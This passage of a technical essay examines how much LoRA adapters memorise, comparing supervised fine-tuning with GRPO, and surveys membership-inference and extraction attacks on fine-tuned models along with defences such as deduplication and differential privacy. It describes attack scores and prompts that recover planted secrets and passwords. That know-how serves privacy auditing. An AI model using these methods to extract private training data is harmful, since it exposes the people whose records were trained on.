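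Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains vectors, here 190 of them, that go in front of the input. They stored about 7,000 bits, roughly ten sequences' worth. I would not take the rate of 0.19 as a general limit on prompt tuning, because this is a single run on a tiny model and *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes getting far more text out of one trained vector. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the amount a model memorises from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, but that doesn't explain such a low rate.

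### Why the figures for larger models are lower bounds

Stopping at 16,000 steps would have made the small model's readings 14–34% too low. Even the last doubling, from 128,000 to 256,000 steps, added 2–7%.

The researchers had the resources to train larger models for little more than those 16,000 steps, with smaller batches. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter at 16,000 steps. When they continued the run, it reached 2.39 at 32,000 steps and 2.53 at 64,000. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter at 16,000 steps, but it may not have been full, because the largest dataset gave the highest figure. Adapters on three Pythia models stored only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter.

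Pretrained models also start at a disadvantage on random data because their predictions are fitted to language. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a random sequence that contains 704 bits of information. An adapter therefore has to cut the encoding by 364 bits on average before the measure counts anything as memorised. When trained on 6,400 sequences, the adapter lowered the average for unseen random sequences to about 840 bits, but it got no training sequence below 704. Its measured capacity was therefore zero, although it had clearly learned something.

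### MLP adapters store more than attention adapters

The adapters with about 37,000 parameters differ mainly in which matrices they change. The one on the MLP matrices stored 51% more bits per parameter than the one on the attention matrices. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. With a higher learning rate, the attention adapter stored nothing, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

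Thinking Machines found that MLP adapters outperform attention adapters in ordinary fine-tuning, and the difference isn't due to size. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP adapter with 240 million. An MLP update changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention update acts through averages over earlier positions.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They trained one-layer models on one set of random sequences and then on another, which made the models forget the first. Putting the old MLP weights back restored some recall of the first set, even though the attention weights still came from training on the second. A simple classifier could identify the sequence being read more than 80% of the time from the attention output, but less than half the time from the MLP output. Attention seems to identify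 the sequence, and the MLP seems to store what comes next. They trained every weight from scratch, but a frozen pretrained model can probably already identify the sequence, in which case an adapter gains most by adding to what the MLP stores.

### The output scale of the frozen model

The frozen weights can also limit what an adapter stores. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* attached the same rank-16 adapter to the pretrained model and to a copy with random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter had stored 2.80 bits per parameter with the pretrained weights and 0.71 with the random weights.

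It would be easy to conclude that an adapter needs the features a model learns in pretraining. The actual cause was much simpler. In the random copy, the highest logit any token could reach was about 3.8, with the other 2,047 near zero. The highest possible probability was then

$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8} + 2047} \approx 0.02$$

At that probability, a token still takes about 5.5 bits to encode, down from 11, however well the adapter has stored it. With one added trainable number that multiplies all the logits, the adapter on the random copy stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 for the adapter on the pretrained model with the same addition.

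*Memorization for Good* (2023) reported that a pretrained GPT-2 could memorise messages using only 1,000 trainable parameters, while a randomly initialised one couldn't do so efficiently. A fixed output scale may partly explain this too.

### Stored bits and exact text

An adapter can store nearly all the bits of a text and still fail to reproduce it. Suppose a model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token text a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining token 0.1. The text's code length is then under 5 bits, so the adapter has stored almost all of it. But if the model always writes its most likely token, it may get the 0.1 token wrong and then diverge from the text, as the Executing Writer did.

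Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A token with a probability above 0.5, and so a code length below one bit, is certain to be the likeliest. They found that a few stubborn tokens stayed below 0.5 even as the rank increased, and the position of the first one largely predicted where the output first went wrong. The average loss followed a smooth law:

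$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = C\, r^{\alpha}\, \ell^{-\beta} + b$$

Here ΔL is the fall in loss per token, r is the rank, and ℓ is the length of the text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and all are positive except b, which can have either sign. The fit was very good, but it gives no information about the stubborn tokens.

Xu and colleagues then changed the training to skip tokens already above 0.5 and focus on the rest. On random text, this raised the share of tokens that a rank-128 adapter for Qwen3-8B got right from 40% to 100%. The adapter had enough capacity for the whole text, but ordinary training hadn't used all of it. This is another reason to treat measured capacities as lower bounds.

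### Supervised targets and rewards

The training method and the data both affect how much of its capacity an adapter uses. Supervised fine-tuning uses every token of the answer as a target, whereas reinforcement learning gives the model a reward for each answer it writes.

Thinking Machines argues that rewards carry very little information. In the simplest policy gradient method, the update from one sampled answer τ is

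$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

where A is how much better the reward was than expected. The gradient depends only on the model and its own sample, so anything new about what the trainer wants has to come through the single number A. If an answer can only be right or wrong, this is about one bit per answer. One of their runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which makes at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

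In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, which total 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school maths from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. An update that small couldn't have stored more than a tiny part of the 7,500 training problems.

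*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tested the argument with planted secrets. The researchers trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Most of the 2,000 prompts asked for a field from a personnel record included in the prompt. A few asked for a random code that appeared only in the training answer, so the adapter had to store it.

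Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached 100% accuracy on new records, but only supervised fine-tuning stored the secrets. It stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes and 60% of those of eight-digit ones. Repetition greatly increased storage of the eight-digit codes. Over three passes through the data, the adapter kept 4.5 of 26.4 bits for a code that appeared once in the training set and 23.8 for one that appeared 16 times. GRPO stored no bits of any secret. It never sampled a correct eight-digit code, so it never received a reward for one.

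The zero for two-digit codes does not show that the adapter learned nothing about them. The measure counts nothing until the code length falls below 6.6 bits, which is the length for someone who knows only that the answer is a two-digit number. For secrets of this kind that appeared 64 times in the training set, the average code length fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits. GRPO sampled 1,536 answers for each secret, of which at most 10 were correct. The code length fell furthest, by 0.48 bits, for the secret with ten correct samples.

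GRPO does store answers that the model already produces often. The researchers also trained both kinds of adapter on three-digit addition, and accuracy rose from 77% for the base model to about 94% for both. To measure how much the adapters had stored about particular sums, the researchers compared the bits saved on training answers with those saved on new ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. This left about 193 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 57 for GRPO. A correct sample in this task contains the whole answer, so rewarding it many times can store that answer. The one-bit limit therefore mainly keeps GRPO from storing content that the model would rarely write on its own, such as a private identifier.

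The comparison used each method's standard settings, which gave GRPO a learning rate ten times lower, so some of the threefold difference may come from smaller updates. Reinforcement learning also leaves traces that the secrets test can't detect. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) scored prompts to detect which ones had been in GRPO training. For two models, a training prompt scored higher than a new one 71% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning leaves a far stronger trace of this kind.

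### From bits to documents

A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it can store

$$40{,}000{,}000 \times 2 = 80{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits} = 10 \text{ megabytes}$$

The adapter file takes up 80 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from much smaller models, and none of these studies measured the capacity of an adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model this way.

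Natural text needs far fewer bits than random tokens because the base model can already predict much of it. At an assumed 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token document takes 3,000 bits, or 1,500 parameters at 2 bits each, so the adapter could hold nearly 27,000 such documents. Thinking Machines estimates that text usually takes about 1 bit per token, which would triple the number of documents.

### Capacity is not content

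An adapter trained on one short document has the same size and capacity as one filled with 27,000 such documents, so its size doesn't show how much of that capacity training used. The adapter can't store more about the document than the 3,000 bits the document contains, and it may store far less if training never used the document's words as targets.

Projecting an adapter's weight update onto token embeddings won't necessarily recover the bits the adapter stores. The bit count comes from running the whole adapted model, where changes in many layers combine to produce each prediction. No single change has to point towards a token embedding, and many would have no useful effect without the others.

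Random sequences are an extreme example because nearly all of their information is in the order of the tokens, which a projection discards. One rank-16 adapter stored about 620,000 bits from 4,096 random sequences, which contain 262,144 tokens in total. Each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary occurs about 128 times, so a perfect list of the tokens in the training data would be the whole vocabulary. Recording exactly how many times each token occurred would take only about 11,000 bits, or 0.4% of the information in the data. Running the adapted model can recover the order, but someone who doesn't know how a sequence begins would first have to guess its opening tokens.

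## What adapters memorise in ordinary fine-tuning

A model trained on natural text, unlike one trained on random tokens, can lower its loss a lot by learning the vocabulary, format and common facts of the texts, without storing any particular passage. How much it still stores depends on the training settings and, most of all, on how often a passage is repeated.

### Three tests for memorised text

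Verbatim extraction means giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues with the exact words. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, count a 50-token passage as memorised if the model, given the text before it and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces the whole passage. A match shows that the base model and adapter together contain the passage, though it may have come from the base model. If the model doesn't reproduce the passage, it may still have memorised it, since a different prompt might work.

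Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in the training set. The attacker computes a score for the text and answers yes if it exceeds a threshold. A simple score is the number of bits by which fine-tuning shortened the text's code length. Researchers usually evaluate an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The attacker must already have the candidate text, so a correct answer recovers no words. It still does harm if membership is itself secret, as with a patient's record in a study of one disease, or if the possible secrets are few enough for the attacker to try them all.

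Planted secrets, or canaries, are records that researchers insert into the training data and then try to recover. The researchers know exactly which records they inserted and how many times, so they can measure the effect of repetition. The results may not apply to other kinds of secrets.

### Samples without a prompt

Wang and Li (2025) report the most reassuring result for LoRA in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers for ten epochs, with either full fine-tuning or rank-16 adapters. They then drew 1,000 samples from each model, prompting it with only a start marker, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. With full fine-tuning, plagiarism increased with model size and with repetition, and paraphrased copying passed 50% when each text appeared 20 times. With LoRA, plagiarism stayed near zero throughout. A looser measure of similarity in meaning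 showed the same pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five samples passed the threshold for a close match.

Sampling without a prompt is a weak test, however. An adapter might reproduce a paper perfectly when given its first ten words, but the test would detect this only if a sample happened to begin with those words. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger extraction attacks might recover more. They also describe LoRA as a method for attention layers, and attention adapters have less capacity than MLP adapters.

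### Planted medical records

Bossy and colleagues used longer prompts and adapted all the layers. They mixed 1,304 medical records about 296 patients into three sets of medical questions, and made ten copies of a random 30% of the records. They tried to extract passages with prompts of 10 to 500 tokens. Before fine-tuning, the models completed fewer than 0.06% of the passages.

The main experiment used federated learning, with three participants and five rounds of training. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on medical questions. The reduction was much smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B. Any participant could extract another's records by prompting the shared model, without seeing a gradient.

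For ordinary training in one place, they varied the rank of an adapter on Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the share of passages that the model completed exactly:

| Rank | Single records | Records with ten copies | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

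Repeating a record in the training data makes the adapter far more than proportionally likely to memorise it. At rank 256, a record that appeared ten times was 86 times as likely to be completed exactly as one that appeared once. The repeated records were chosen at random, so the repetition must have caused the difference.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain the zero at rank 4. An adapter of that rank on this model has about 6 million parameters, so it could hold about 12 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The 391 repeated records would need about a tenth of that, assuming 1,000 tokens per record and 3 bits per token. The medical questions competed for the space, but storing a record that appears ten times lowers the loss more than storing one that appears once.

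The table doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because Bossy and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank rose. They warn that, for most ranks, a poorly chosen learning rate can cause considerable memorisation. They attribute Wang and Li's near-zero results to GPT-2's small size, though the lack of prompts in that study probably contributed.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same trend with rank on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The attack's AUC was 0.850 after full fine-tuning, 0.638 with a rank-1,024 adapter and 0.528 at rank 256. The lower ranks also reduced prediction quality somewhat.

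### Two hundred passwords

In *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) planted 200 passwords from RockYou, a well-known password list, in customer-support messages. They deliberately overfitted an adapter for OPT-1.3B by training it for 200 epochs. Prompting the model with "My credential is" then recovered 37 of the passwords.

The count of 37 may overstate what the adapter stored, because the recovered passwords tended to be the simpler ones, and a model may guess strings like "1234567890" without any fine-tuning. Checking this requires the same test on the untuned model. The count may also understate what was stored, because all 200 passwords followed the same words in training. A model that had learned them perfectly would give each a probability of about 0.5% after that prompt, so the 163 missing passwords may also have been in the weights.

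### Stronger membership attacks

Adapters are particularly exposed to membership inference because anyone who can run one also has its base model. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) used the base model to correct for texts that are easy to predict even without training on them. Their best attack on a Llama-2 7B adapter trained for three epochs on medical exam questions had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.689 without the correction. After ten epochs, the best AUC approached 1.0 on some models, although they had already begun to predict new text less well. Bossy and colleagues also found that memorisation kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving, so stopping training early reduces leakage with little loss of accuracy.

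A stronger attack came from Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. They look only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. For each such position t, let δ_t be the log-probability of the correct token after fine-tuning minus its value before. The score is

$$\mathrm{EZ} = \frac{\sum_t \max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_t \max(-\delta_t, 0)}$$

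This works because training adjusts the weights most for tokens that the model predicts badly, and only when those tokens occur in the training texts. The adjustment leaves a trace even when the token still isn't the model's top prediction.

On a Llama-2 7B adapter trained on news stories from AG News, the attack found 46.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. The best earlier attack found 15.8%. If an attacker had 10,000 candidate texts, 100 of them from the training set, the attack would flag about 47 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so about two thirds of the flagged texts would not be training texts.

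The same attack also shows how much less LoRA leaks than full fine-tuning. This table gives the share of training texts it found at 1% false positives on another news collection, XSum:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA's advantage shrinks from a factor of 55 to 6 as the model grows. Tests on small models, like Wang and Li's, therefore make adapters look safer than they are on larger models.

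Attacks are still improving. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the fine-tuned and reference models over many short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned model does better. On one set of synthetic lessons, its method identified 14.6% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6.1% for the best earlier method.

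### Does LoRA leak less because it learns less?

An adapter that has learned little will also leak little, so a fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning has to match how much each has learned. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) matched them on training loss and found them about equally vulnerable to attack on Llama-2 7B. *SOFT* (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B to the same performance with both methods and found that LoRA leaked less, although two of the attacks still succeeded.

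The two results are compatible. Training loss measures how well a model fits its training texts, which is close to what a membership attack measures, so comparing models at equal training loss removes most of the difference. Developers usually care about performance on new text, and when models are matched on that, LoRA does seem to give some protection. Bossy and colleagues followed Llama 3.2 3B through training and also found that the LoRA model had memorised less at similar accuracy.

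### Where the memorised text is in the update

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) reconstructed all 560 update matrices of a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, seven for each of the model's 80 layers. They divided each entry by the corresponding original weight to get the relative change. About 14% of the weights changed by more than 1%, and about 0.15% by more than 100%. The large relative changes were mostly in the earliest layers, where they were about seven times as common in attention matrices as in MLP matrices.

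The reported percentages don't support the word "sparse" in Ma and colleagues' conclusion that sparse, localised changes were enough. If the weights were roughly Gaussian and every one changed by the same tiny amount, 0.19% of a typical weight, then 0.15% of them would be so close to zero that they changed by more than 100%, and 15% would change by more than 1%. These figures almost exactly match the reported ones. The concentration of changes in early layers is a separate finding, but it could also come partly from smaller original weights there.

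The adapter also didn't store the text it helped to extract. Ma and colleagues trained it on passages from 43 other books, with instructions to recall the text that follows a given beginning. The instruct model reproduced almost nothing of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* before this training, but afterwards its continuations had a median word overlap of about 0.9 with the original. This was close to the result for the pretrained model, which had already memorised the book. For books published online after the model's training cutoff, the overlap stayed near zero. The adapter had undone the instruct model's tendency not to recite memorised text. Comparing the model with and without the adapter would therefore wrongly suggest that the adapter contained *Alice*, so an adapter trained on other text is the better control.

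Marinelli and Eckhoff looked for the layer that responded most differently to real and altered passwords, and chose the first MLP matrix of the 22nd layer. After they edited that matrix, the prompt recovered none of the 37 passwords, but the model's accuracy on Wikipedia text fell from 40% to 10%. A gentler edit left five passwords recoverable and accuracy at 32%. The stronger edit may have damaged the model too much for it to recite anything, so the result doesn't show that the passwords were in that matrix.

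Ran and colleagues provide better evidence by changing which matrices they trained, while adjusting the rank to keep the number of parameters similar. These are the AUCs of their best attack on Llama-2 adapters trained on AG News:

| Adapted matrices | AUC |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.765 |
| Gate, up and down | 0.755 |
| Gate only | 0.706 |
| Up only | 0.692 |
| Query, key, value and attention output | 0.601 |
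| Down only | 0.585 |

Adapters on the gate and up matrices leaked the most, but an output-side lookup can't read those matrices. Adapters on the attention matrices or the down matrix alone leaked much less. The down matrix may hold more when it is trained with the other two, but a lookup could still easily miss much of what an adapter has memorised.

### Failed prompts and plausible word lists

Extraction can fail because the model gives a single correct token a lower probability than an alternative, but sampling from the model's probabilities can still recover the passage. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and the alternative 0.6, and the other 49 tokens of the passage have 0.99 each, sampling will produce the whole passage in about a quarter of attempts.

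The prompt matters as much. Bossy and colleagues extracted more of the same passages with longer prompts, so an attacker who knows most of a medical record can recover the rest more easily than one who knows only how such records begin. Membership scores can also detect training texts that the model never reproduces. In many of Ilić and colleagues' tests, the evidence of membership came entirely from tokens the model would have predicted incorrectly.

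Conversely, a sensible projected word list can appear even when the adapter has stored no passage. Every medical record and question in Bossy and colleagues' data pushes the model towards medical vocabulary. Their rank-4 adapter might well give a convincing list of medical terms, although it completed none of the repeated records exactly. A good list is therefore evidence of the training data's subject and some of its content words, but little evidence of whether anyone could extract a record.

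### Publishing an adapter trained on private text

Someone deciding whether to publish an adapter can test it first. The results bear on different grades of recovery:

| Test result | What an outsider could probably recover |
|---|---|
| A word list fits the training text better than a wrong adapter's list does | The subject and some content words |
| Training texts get high membership scores | Confirmation of texts the outsider already has |
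| The model answers questions about the text that other adapters get wrong | Facts |
| The model completes passages that other adapters and the pretrained model can't | Exact text, especially if repeated |

It also helps to plant a few invented records in the training data, some once and some ten times, and try to extract them after training. If the extraction works, the adapter is unsafe to publish. If it fails, a better prompt may still recover real records.

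The easiest protection is to remove duplicates. No published study appears to have directly measured the effect of deduplication on adapters, but the difference between 49.0% and 0.6% in Bossy and colleagues' rank-256 adapter suggests a large benefit. Finding near-copies, such as a quoted email or a form letter, requires searching for similar passages as well as identical ones. Removing names and numbers also helps, but in a test cited by Bossy and colleagues, none of three de-identification tools removed everything from the same collection of medical records.

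Some changes to training reduce memorisation with little loss of performance. Ran and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.95, which randomly switches off most of the trainable units at each step, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 while performance stayed fairly stable. Leaving out the gate and up matrices lowered the AUC from 0.775 to 0.654 on medical questions, with a moderate loss of performance. Weight decay made no difference. Bossy and colleagues reduced memorisation further with Goldfish loss, which leaves random tokens out of the training loss. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes that this method has no formal guarantee.

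Differentially private training does have one. It limits the influence of each example on the gradient and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A small ε means that the finished adapter would have been almost as likely without the example, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ran and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-2 adapters. The increases in perplexity below follow from their validation losses:

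| ε | AUC, news | AUC, medical | Perplexity, news | Perplexity, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.765 | 0.775 | | |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.527 | +13% | +15% |
| 1 | 0.527 | 0.515 | +17% | +20% |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.516 | +139% | +69% |

Training also took 7 to 31 times as long. Even ε = 10 reduced these attacks almost to guessing, although its formal guarantee is very weak, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. However, *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports a single example on a small model, GPT-2 Small, in which an attacker tampered with training to force memorisation and extracted a social security number despite differentially private training.

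The guarantee also covers one example at a time. If a record appears ten times, ε for that record is effectively ten times as large, so private training doesn't replace deduplication. It can't protect an adapter meant to store a single document either, because an adapter that hardly depends on the document can't reproduce it.

LoRA's own randomness is not enough to protect the training data. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* compares the random initialisation of LoRA's A matrix to added noise, and in its experiments lower ranks made membership inference harder but the model less accurate. However, Ran and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.775 when attacking adapters that had the same kind of randomness and a rank of only 4.

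If the owner withholds the adapter and offers the model only through an online service, outsiders cannot project its weights or record its activations. If the service also hides token probabilities, the membership attacks described here no longer work directly. Outsiders can still prompt the model for memorised passages, and Rane could often identify the domain of the training data from generated text alone. The owner also has to host the model, and users cannot run or inspect it themselves.
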